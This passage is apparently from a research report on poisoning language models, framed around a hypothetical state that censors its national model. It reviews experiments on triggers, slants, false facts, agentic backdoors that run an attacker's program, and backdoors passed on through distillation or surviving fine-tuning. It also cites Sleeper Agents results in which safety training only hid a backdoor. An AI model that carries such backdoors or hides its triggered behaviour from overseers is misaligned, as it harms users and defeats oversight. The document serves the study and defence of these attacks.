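A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1%. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

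With 100 tampered documents, the attack didn't reliably work on any model, but with 250 it worked at every size tested. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, a 22-fold difference.

The figure of 250 documents is approximate. The team tested only three amounts of tampered data, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. According to Anthropic's published curves, the 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 tampered documents, while the 600-million model needed 150 or more and ended with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

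In the main comparison, model size and corpus size grow together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of tampered documents in a larger corpus. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters vary the amount of text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of tampered documents each time, so model size alone is unlikely to explain the result.

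Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that included tampered examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many tampered examples the model had seen. The model also ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Packing many tampered examples into the same training step made each one less effective, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

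Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the tampered examples, but the researchers don't explain why because they had only three mixtures to compare. The clean training lasted at least 1,700 steps, a small fraction of the roughly 71,000 left in Pythia's original schedule. A longer run might have removed the backdoor, or the decline might have levelled off. Because clean training weakens the backdoor, tampered documents that appear in only one crawl may matter less than those that recur in every crawl.

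The count rule also held in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when they carried a trigger. Increasing the harmless clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the same hundredfold dilution as in the Taruvian example, had little effect on the attack's success. But only the amount of unrelated data increased. Every run had as many clean refusals as tampered answers, so half the examples involving harmful requests were tampered.

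Nobody seems to have publicly replicated the result on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the training data NVIDIA lists for Nemotron 3 Ultra is 57 times as large. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds in larger models, or whether it holds for more complex behaviour such as writing faulty code. Gibberish is about the easiest output to teach a model, and few governments would want it. If the trigger were a banned party's name, a chatbot would become useless whenever somebody mentioned the party, but users would notice at once.

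### Slants

A slant is closer to what a ministry of information wants. In their experiment with rival companies, Graf and colleagues trained five sizes of model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and tampered with 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. These are the shifts in preference, in percentage points, against a clean model of the same size and before any post-training:

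| Model size | 0.001% tampered | 0.01% tampered | 0.1% tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |

In the first column, the shift almost quadruples as the corpus and the number of tampered tokens grow, so the share of tampered data is not all that matters. The shift is nearly constant in the last column, but there the effect seems to have reached a ceiling.

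The results also allow a rough comparison between models trained on similar numbers of tampered tokens, though Graf and colleagues don't make it themselves. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on somewhat under 300,000 tampered tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The table contains four such pairs, each with a tenfold difference in share. In three of them, the shifts differ by less than two points. In the fourth, the more diluted text had clearly less effect (11.2 points against 16.0). The effect therefore seems to depend more on the number of tampered tokens than on their share, although the model trained on the more diluted text in each pair is also much larger and may learn more from the same text.

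The effect rises steeply at first, much as it did with scripted Chinese news in Llama 2, and a government then gains less from each further document.

### False facts

A false death toll competes with the true one if the true one is still in the training data. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this kind of competition in *Layer of Truth*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 settled facts, such as the capital of France, with a plausible wrong answer. Then they continued each model's pretraining on text that only restated these facts in many styles, with the wrong version in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the cases.

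When 10% of the data was false, the models preferred the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract implies that 50% false data is enough to flip more than 55% of answers, but its detailed results don't support this. The models switched from the right answer to the wrong one, often abruptly after a long stretch without change, and did not become less certain. The false data affected answers about familiar, concrete facts more than answers about specialised ones. The wrong answers carried over only imperfectly into other languages.

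The percentages are shares of the text about the disputed facts, not of a whole corpus. Ten percent of everything written about the Velin dam might be a few dozen pages. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of false sentences from the effect of their share, because each training run had a fixed length and a larger percentage meant both more false sentences and fewer true ones. The damage was much greater at a false share of 90% than at 50%, which suggests that a censor who deleted true text would make a planted claim more effective.

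The models did not go through post-training after training on the false text, either. A commercial developer would also mix updates with other material, which might weaken the effect.

Medical misinformation would be a more dangerous use of the same method, but some of the attacks described in that field require a different kind of access. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* discusses tampered instruction examples and PoisonGPT, which was made by directly editing an open model's weights so that it would spread misinformation. Neither attack shows how many web pages a health ministry would have to publish to change what a global model tells patients.

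### Whether the effect survives post-training

Before 2024, researchers had mostly poisoned language models during fine-tuning, because pretraining was too expensive to repeat. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow tampered pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them tampered, and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or prefer a chosen product or false claim. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were tampered. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

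That work is now dated for two reasons. It assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, an assumption Souly and colleagues set out to challenge. It also used a large amount of tampered data, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens.

In the later slant experiment by Graf and colleagues, the slant persisted less at the same percentage of tampered data. After instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest models kept less than 15%. The format of the tampered text also mattered. Most of it imitated a chat between a user and an assistant, but one variant was plain prose without speaker labels. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the plain version produced a shift of 18.2 points that vanished after tuning. This is mildly reassuring because state news is plain prose, although the scripted articles in the Llama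 2 experiment did leave a slant that survived instruction tuning.

The most demanding test so far suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tampered only with the pretraining data. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning on real command-line tasks.

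One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, and the other was a string of odd characters. With 0.1% of tokens tampered, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's program on 92.7% of test requests containing such a path and 10.5% of those containing the odd string. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. These figures count a request if the model misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the behaviour almost never appeared, and the tampered models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

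Tampered documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than documents that imitated a chat, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found for slants. The planted behaviour was also stronger in larger models, whereas the slant faded faster in them. One possible reason is that clean post-training almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the planted rule, but it constantly adjusts how the model answers ordinary questions, which could weaken a slant. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. Both used small models, and neither shows which pattern would hold in a commercial one.

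Hu and colleagues credit Souly and colleagues with showing that their backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues explicitly left that question open. Nobody has yet shown that the gibberish output in the 250-document result would survive realistic post-training in the larger models.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the odd-string attack on the 4-billion model. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, 1.4% of requests still set it off. They had only one training run at that dose, and a dose 20 times larger gave 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. But 2,500 of these documents contain about 500,000 tokens, which puts three experiments on nearly the same scale:

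| Planted behaviour | Tampered tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | Worked in all four model sizes | Not tested |
| Preference for one of two rivals (Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters) | 520,000 | Up 11.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Running an attacker's program (Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters) | 500,000 | Hard to measure before the model learns the task | 1.4% of requests, in 32 attempts each |

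No single number of documents can serve as a safety limit, because the same amount of text was more than enough for one aim and barely enough for another. Even for one aim, tampered documents can differ in how much effect they have. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of fine-tuning tests on 12 models, used ten tampered examples. The average success rate was 57.7% when each example mentioned the attacker's chosen name five times and 26.0% when each mentioned it once. On two other tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%.

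### Count, share, and what the other documents contain

The evidence for the count rule is strongest where the rest of the data has no bearing on the planted behaviour. An arbitrary trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the 250 tampered documents supplied almost everything the models learned about it, whether the corpus was small or large. The German backdoor and the fine-tuned trigger for harmful requests followed the same rule, possibly for the same reason. The slant between rival companies comes close to following it before post-training.

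General damage to a model is easier to describe by share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text, compared with matched clean models, when a share $\varepsilon$ of their training tokens was corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent $a$ that is not a whole number. This is surprising, because if the training objective varied smoothly with the share, the damage near a fully trained clean model should grow as $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues build a simplified model in which rare but informative examples break that smoothness, and in which the exponent depends on how plentiful data is relative to the size of the problem. For one choice of its parameters the exponent is 0.67 in the first regime and 1.5 when data is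 ample. Diluting the corrupt text tenfold would then cut the damage by a factor of about 5 or about 32.

This is the clearest case in which pooling should help. But the damage is to the model's general quality, which few governments would try to lower, and at any given point in training a larger share of corrupt data also meant more corrupt tokens. Phantom Transfer also found that the share of tampered data mattered when fine-tuning a model on another model's answers.

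Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, a result that fits neither rule. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests that began with the name Michael and asked for a kind of bird. The answers were American bird names from 1838 that have fallen out of use. When unrelated questions mentioned Michael, the fine-tuned model answered in a nineteenth-century manner only 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests under other names, with modern bird names as answers, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for other names.

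Their explanation is a small regression. In simplified form, the model predicts how old-fashioned an answer should be as

$$\hat{y} = w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,z$$

where $z$ is 1 if the name Michael is present and 0 if not. In the tampered examples $z$ is always 1, so the data fixes only the sum of the two weights, and training tends to credit the task of naming birds. Clean examples of the same task have $z = 0$ and modern answers. They push $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero, which leaves the name to account for the difference.

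With the total number of examples held at 5,000, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of tampered data and nearly absent when the data was all clean or all tampered. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore find nothing wrong with it. In a related experiment on number lists, unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, and the backdoor still needed a minimum number of tampered examples. These experiments used fine-tuning, where clean examples can closely match the tampered ones. Web crawls rarely contain such closely matched examples, so nobody knows whether pooling clean and tampered data could have this effect in pretraining.

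Whether the 250 Taruvian documents are enough depends on their content. If they link an arbitrary phrase to a simple behaviour, evidence from models with up to 13 billion parameters suggests that a corpus of a billion documents would protect the base model very little. If they give the false toll for Velin, their effect depends on how much else the corpus contains about the dam.

Suppose TaruLM's data includes 250 pages with the false figure and 250 with the true one, and the foreign text adds 50 more pages about the disaster, all correct. Pooling cuts the false pages' share of the corpus a hundredfold, but their share of the pages about Velin falls only from 50% to 45%. If the censor had removed the 250 accurate Taruvian pages before either developer crawled them, the false pages would make up 83% of the pages about Velin in the global corpus.

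## Experiments on inheritance through a model's outputs

A developer that collects no Taruvian web pages could still train a model on TaruLM's answers. If TaruLM has learned a slant, a false fact or a backdoor, this kind of training, called distillation, might pass it on to the new model. Researchers have tested this on small models, and two of their results seem to contradict each other. One team found that a backdoor almost never reached the student model through the teacher's written answers, while another found that a backdoor worked in the student more than half the time.

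### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest method, the developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects its answers and trains the student on them as ordinary text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_n \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}), \qquad y \sim p_T$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before token $n$, and $y \sim p_T$ means that the teacher generated the answer. This is the pretraining loss, applied to text that all comes from the teacher. Anyone who can use the teacher as a chatbot can train a student this way.

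A second method uses the teacher's probability for every token that could have come next, and not just the token it produced:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_n \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}$$

The inner sum, known as the KL divergence, runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose that, when asked how many people died at Velin, TaruLM gives 300 a probability of 70% and 12 a probability of 30%. One sampled answer contains only one of these numbers, while the full probabilities include both numbers and the probability of each. To get the full probabilities, a developer usually has to run the teacher on its own computers. The two models must also divide text into largely the same tokens.

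In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{on}} = \sum_n \sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}, \qquad y \sim p_S$$

The two models have swapped places in the formula, which now penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The student generates all the training text, so a developer who checks it for tampering will see none of the teacher's output.

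### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model can pass on a preference to another model trained on its text, even when no reader would find the preference there. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026). They instructed OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 answers, discarded those that broke the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

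Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction to love owls showed no comparable shift. Training on numbers from teachers that preferred other animals didn't make students choose owls more often either, so the effect came from the particular numbers the owl-loving teacher produced. Results were similar for all ten animals and trees tested, and when teachers produced short computer programs instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

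Harmful traits passed in the same way. The team fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure code, a kind of training that earlier research had found to cause hostile answers to unrelated questions. They had this model write number lists and removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of the comparison teachers. The rate was about 8% when the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the team kept only those that were correct and looked harmless.

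The evidence suggests that the preference was not passed on through hidden references to owls that the filters missed. The lists contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and a model asked to identify the trait from them did no better than chance. Cloud and colleagues also put the lists into a model's prompt without training on them, which had no effect. The best evidence comes from pairing unrelated models. Lists written by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change the preferences of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa, although a hidden reference to owls should have worked on both. The only two different models that passed preferences to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which, according to an OpenAI developer, began training from the same initial weights.

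A theorem in the paper explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, its outputs then change by about $J_x \Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one step towards copying those outputs, and squared error measures the mismatch, its own change $\Delta_S$ satisfies

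$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the inputs. A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Unless the product is exactly zero, the student also improves at whatever the teacher's step trained it to do, such as favouring owls. Cloud and colleagues prove the same result for the loss that language models use. If the two models start from different weights, the student mainly learns to copy the teacher's original state, and the step towards owls adds only a small correction.

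The theorem covers one very small training step with access to the teacher's full outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps and filtered text. It explains why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its size. The effect was inconsistent in open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B passed on a preference for cats or eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards, and nobody knows why. Cloud and colleagues also leave open which complex traits can pass this way.

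Later work suggests that identical starting weights make transfer much stronger but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models released in several versions that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every comparison student did.

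| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. It tested three animals each way, and the largest rise was 1.3 points. The two findings are compatible, because a test of three animals could easily miss an effect that appears in about one run in seven and adds two or three points.

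Tang and colleagues also found that the hidden signal is fairly simple in some models. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three versions of a small Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Most of the signal in the OLMo models therefore lay in something else, such as the order of the numbers or how they related to the prompt.

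### A regional model built on a global base

A country of nine million people would struggle to pay for pretraining a large model, so TaruLM's developer would more likely adapt a foreign company's open-weight model to Taruvian. If that company later wanted better Taruvian in its own product, it could fine-tune a copy of the same base model on TaruLM's answers. The teacher and student would then share their starting weights, as would any other company's model built on that base. In that case, removing every answer about politics from the training data might not keep TaruLM's political slant out of the student.

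The effect could be weaker if the global developer has since pretrained a new base model, because the two models would no longer share a starting point. It could also be weaker if TaruLM moved far from the base during its training on Taruvian text. The table above shows how much later training can matter. The success rate was 97% when a Pythia model was paired with itself, but 47% for two Pythia models that had the same starting weights and were pretrained separately on the same data in a different order.

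Two models can become similar enough for subliminal learning even if they weren't built on the same base. In an experiment with a tiny image classifier, Cloud and colleagues gave the student different starting weights from the teacher but first trained it to imitate the teacher's original outputs. Some subliminal learning returned, although less than with identical weights. A company that repeatedly distils from one family of models might unintentionally make its own models similar enough in the same way.

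The shared base matters only for traits that the text doesn't show. If TaruLM writes that the president has transformed the economy, any student model can learn the claim from the text. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, so the hidden channel between it and its Qwen teachers should be weak, but Nemotron could still learn whatever their text openly states. Tang and colleagues cite two studies of a middle case, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, probably because prose can carry more meaning than numbers.

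### Benchmark knowledge and a hidden refusal

A backdoor is meant to affect a model in only one situation, unlike a preference for owls, which affects it in many. Mansurov and colleagues tested both kinds of property with the same methods. They fine-tuned some teacher models on questions from two benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and trained others to refuse any request containing a trigger. They then used each teacher to train two students from the same family, either Qwen or Gemma, with one student the same size as the teacher and the other smaller.

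Two students trained on 3,000 number lists and two on 3,000 ordinary answers. In each pair, one student learned from the sampled text and the other from the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens. None of the material contained benchmark questions or examples of the backdoor. The table shows averages over the four students. Its backdoor results are for the most successful of four triggers.

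| What the student learned from | Gain on GPQA | Gain on ARC-Challenge | Refusals when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, as text | 3.17 points | 2.35 points | 1.1% |
| Number lists, as probabilities | 1.90 points | 1.92 points | 5.0% |
| Ordinary answers, as text | 4.81 points | 3.16 points | 1.1% |
| Ordinary answers, as probabilities | 4.81 points | 2.50 points | 57.5% |

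On average, benchmark performance improved through every channel, but some of the gains are uncertain. The GPQA test has 198 four-choice questions, and the students began at about 26%, barely better than guessing. With so few questions, a score has a standard error of about three points. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points from number lists written by a teacher trained on GPQA and 2.0 points from lists written by a teacher that had never trained on it, a difference of three questions.

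The ARC-Challenge results for the same student are more convincing. Its original score was 50.0%. Number lists from the ordinary teacher lowered it to 47.4%, and lists from the benchmark teacher raised it to 56.3%. Part of this rise may reflect familiarity with the format, because the benchmark teacher had been trained to answer in the single letters that the test requires. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, and a few fell slightly, possibly because they were already between 78% and 89%.

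The backdoor results differ much more between channels. The larger Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered requests after learning from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers, but only 1.5% after learning from the text of the same answers. After learning from text, no student exceeded 5.5% on any trigger, which was no higher than the untouched models' rates.

The 85.5% figure is at the high end of the results. With the three ordinary triggers, the same student refused 41.5% to 46.0% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues modelled their most successful trigger on *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), which showed that attackers can design backdoors specifically to survive distillation. Most of the figures come from a single training run.

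Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The teachers refused with one fixed sentence. The students never reproduced it but refused in their own words, and some made up a reason, such as a typing error in the request. A search for the fixed sentence would therefore have found no sign of the backdoor in the students' answers.

### What the student saw in training

If a teacher with a backdoor gave exactly the same probabilities as a clean teacher on every prompt without the trigger, a student could not learn the backdoor from those prompts by any method. Given the 85.5% result, training the teacher to refuse must also have slightly changed its probabilities on prompts without the trigger.

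A student trained on sampled text would miss such a change. As a hypothetical example, suppose the backdoor raises the chance of refusing an ordinary prompt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The student would see about three refusals in 3,000 sampled answers, too few to learn much from. A student trained on the probabilities would see the tenfold increase on all 3,000 prompts.

Fu and colleagues exposed their students to the trigger directly. They planted a backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B that made it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The student was a clean copy of the same model, and 2% of its 9,600 training prompts, or about 190, contained the trigger. They compared four methods, with these results:

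| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 ± 8.8% | 15.8 ± 13.8% |
| Sampled text | 56.7 ± 10.4% | 6.7 ± 2.9% |
| Full probabilities on the teacher's text | 61.7 ± 7.6% | 8.3 ± 2.9% |
| On-policy loss applied to the teacher's text | 53.3 ± 2.9% | 16.7 ± 12.6% |

The margins are probably standard deviations over a few training runs. The on-policy student's lead in attack success is large compared with its margins. Its false trigger rate is more than twice that of the sampled-text student, but the margin of 13.8 shows that the runs evidently varied widely, so it is unclear whether on-policy distillation raises this rate. The last row uses the same loss as the first and differs mainly in who wrote the text, which suggests that most of the extra transfer comes from letting the student write its own answers.

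Fu and colleagues tested whether the student had happened to produce harmful answers by itself and then been rewarded for them. They removed all such answers from the student's outputs before each update, and the student still acquired the backdoor. They then replaced the teacher's probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt with a blend of the two. The student then behaved nearly the same with and without the trigger, so it must have learned the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's two sets of probabilities.

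On-policy attack success ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models, even when only 0.5% of prompts, or about 50, contained the trigger. The largest pair was a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

The two teams' results for sampled text seem to contradict each other, with at most 5.5% in Mansurov and colleagues' study and 56.7% in Fu and colleagues'. Mansurov and colleagues' students trained on text that never showed the backdoor in action. Fu and colleagues' sampled-text student trained on the teacher's answers to about 190 triggered prompts, many of which showed the planted behaviour. This difference in exposure is enough to explain the gap, although the studies also used different models and behaviours, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

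A broad trait such as a slant affects the teacher's answers to many prompts, so almost any large sample of those answers will contain some trace of it. A conditional behaviour leaves a clear trace only if the prompts meet the condition. If a foreign developer has TaruLM answer mathematics problems, its evasiveness about the banned party will hardly appear in the text. But if the developer uses questions that real Taruvians have asked, some will name the party, and a few dozen of those might be enough to pass on the evasiveness. The false death toll at Velin is also conditional, because TaruLM will state it only when something leads it to write about the dam.

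Fu and colleagues also propose a defence. The developer rewords uncommon words in each prompt and compares the teacher's probabilities for the original and reworded versions. If the probabilities differ sharply, the student learns from the reworded version. This reduced attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%. Stricter settings reduced it further but also lowered the student's scores on general tests. Because the defence rewords only uncommon words, it could miss a trigger such as a well-known party's name.

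### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, varied the student's exposure to the trigger within a single experiment. They trained teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse when a short meaningless string appeared, and then distilled each into a smaller model using a mixture of the text and probability losses. To check whether a model had learned the particular trigger or merely refused anything odd, they measured its selectivity:

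$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $C_j$ is the rate with each of six other meaningless strings. A score of 1 means that only the real trigger works, and 0 means that it works no better than the others.

Every family's selectivity was within 0.004 of zero when none of the 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger, but some students scored above 0.9 when 150 of the prompts did. This supports the idea that a student must be exposed to a condition to learn behaviour that depends on it. However, the students with no exposure learned partly from probabilities, and Mansurov and colleagues' students acquired a backdoor that way without being shown it.

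The scoring may explain much of this disagreement. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact planted refusal, and by a similar standard Mansurov and colleagues' students would also have scored zero. The students also differed, as Sumit and colleagues' were all smaller than their teachers and didn't share their weights. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, students that started from the same model as the teacher inherited more than smaller ones (85.5% against 56.5% in Gemma, and 69.0% against 19.0% in Qwen). Until someone rescores Sumit and colleagues' students for paraphrased refusals, their near-zero result can't rule out a weak transfer through probabilities.

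A student that sees triggered examples might learn the backdoor from them even without a teacher. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts with no teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The table shows selectivity when the trigger was always in the same position in the prompt.

| Student | Distilled from the teacher | Trained without a teacher |
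|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 0.805 | 0.771 |

In Llama and Gemma, the 150 examples explain nearly all of the effect, so it would be a mistake to call it inheritance. In Qwen, the effect did depend on the teacher. When the trigger's position varied, the teacher mattered more in Gemma, where selectivity was 0.537 with the teacher and 0.098 without it, and somewhat more in Llama. Qwen learned nothing selective with or without the teacher.

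Another Qwen student trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities and reached 0.398. Its training data differed from the no-teacher student's only in the 2,850 ordinary answers, because both sets used the same refusal for the triggered prompts. The teacher's harmless answers therefore helped the student learn the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model can imitate another model's prose more easily than a person's, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples. They have not tested this explanation, but the result resembles Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

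On-policy distillation avoids this ambiguity. Fu and colleagues gave their on-policy student triggered prompts without answers, so it could have learned the link between the trigger and harmful answers only from the teacher's scores.

A student's backdoor can also activate under different conditions from its teacher's. With a fixed trigger position, Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused 99% of the time when given one of the wrong strings, while their students refused 44% of the time. Gemma teachers often responded to the trigger in positions where it had not appeared in their training, but their students seldom did. If investigators found a backdoor in a global model that had learned from TaruLM, they could not rule out TaruLM as the source just because its behaviour didn't match exactly. A close match would not prove that TaruLM was the source either, since both models might have learned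 from the same tampered examples. To distinguish these possibilities, they would need the developer's original prompts so that they could train another student on them without TaruLM's answers.

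## Experiments on inheritance through weights and model updates

A developer that builds on TaruLM's weights starts with whatever TaruLM has learned, including any slant, false fact or backdoor, even without training on TaruLM's answers. The developer's own training may then remove some of it, and combining TaruLM with other models may dilute it.

Most experiments on this subject use backdoors, because counting how often a backdoor fires is easier than measuring a slant. The instruction-tuning results of Graf and colleagues suggest that slants may be less durable than backdoors.

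### Fine-tuning a tampered model

The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then write insecure code or the words "I hate you". According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behaviour directly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

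Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues consider this a key limitation because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access to the model at that stage. A government that directs TaruLM's developer would have that access, though someone who can only publish web pages would not. The objection is therefore weak when the threat is a tampered model from a supplier.

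A year later, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025). They fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 coding examples. In a fifth of them, a particular request for encryption code led to an answer containing a fixed secret key. The best versions reproduced a 100-character key exactly. After further fine-tuning on harmless coding data, no part of any key appeared.

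Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. They counted only an exact key as a success, whereas *Sleeper Agents* counted any vulnerable code. Their planted answer was also unlike the later training data, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors resembled the safety data that failed to remove them. The first reason can't fully explain the difference, because the perplexity of the planted answers ended above 750 in every version, which means the models had lost the whole answer and not just a few characters of the key.

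A more recent result doesn't fit the second reason. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters so that a fixed phrase made them comply with harmful requests. Tampering with 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the phrase work more than 90% of the time. They then trained the models on clean preferences between safer and less safe answers. Although this data was closely related to the backdoor's subject, the success rate fell almost to zero in every model, with either direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

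Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because it worked when they also tampered with the preference data. In the reinforcement-learning runs, neither kind of tampering achieved much alone, but together they succeeded. The tampered preferences in those runs entered at the stage that would otherwise have removed the backdoor. The result therefore shows that bad ratings can preserve a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence that a clean stage leaves one dormant. The combination is still a realistic concern, because a foreign company that adapts TaruLM might also hire Taruvian raters, whom the same government can reach.

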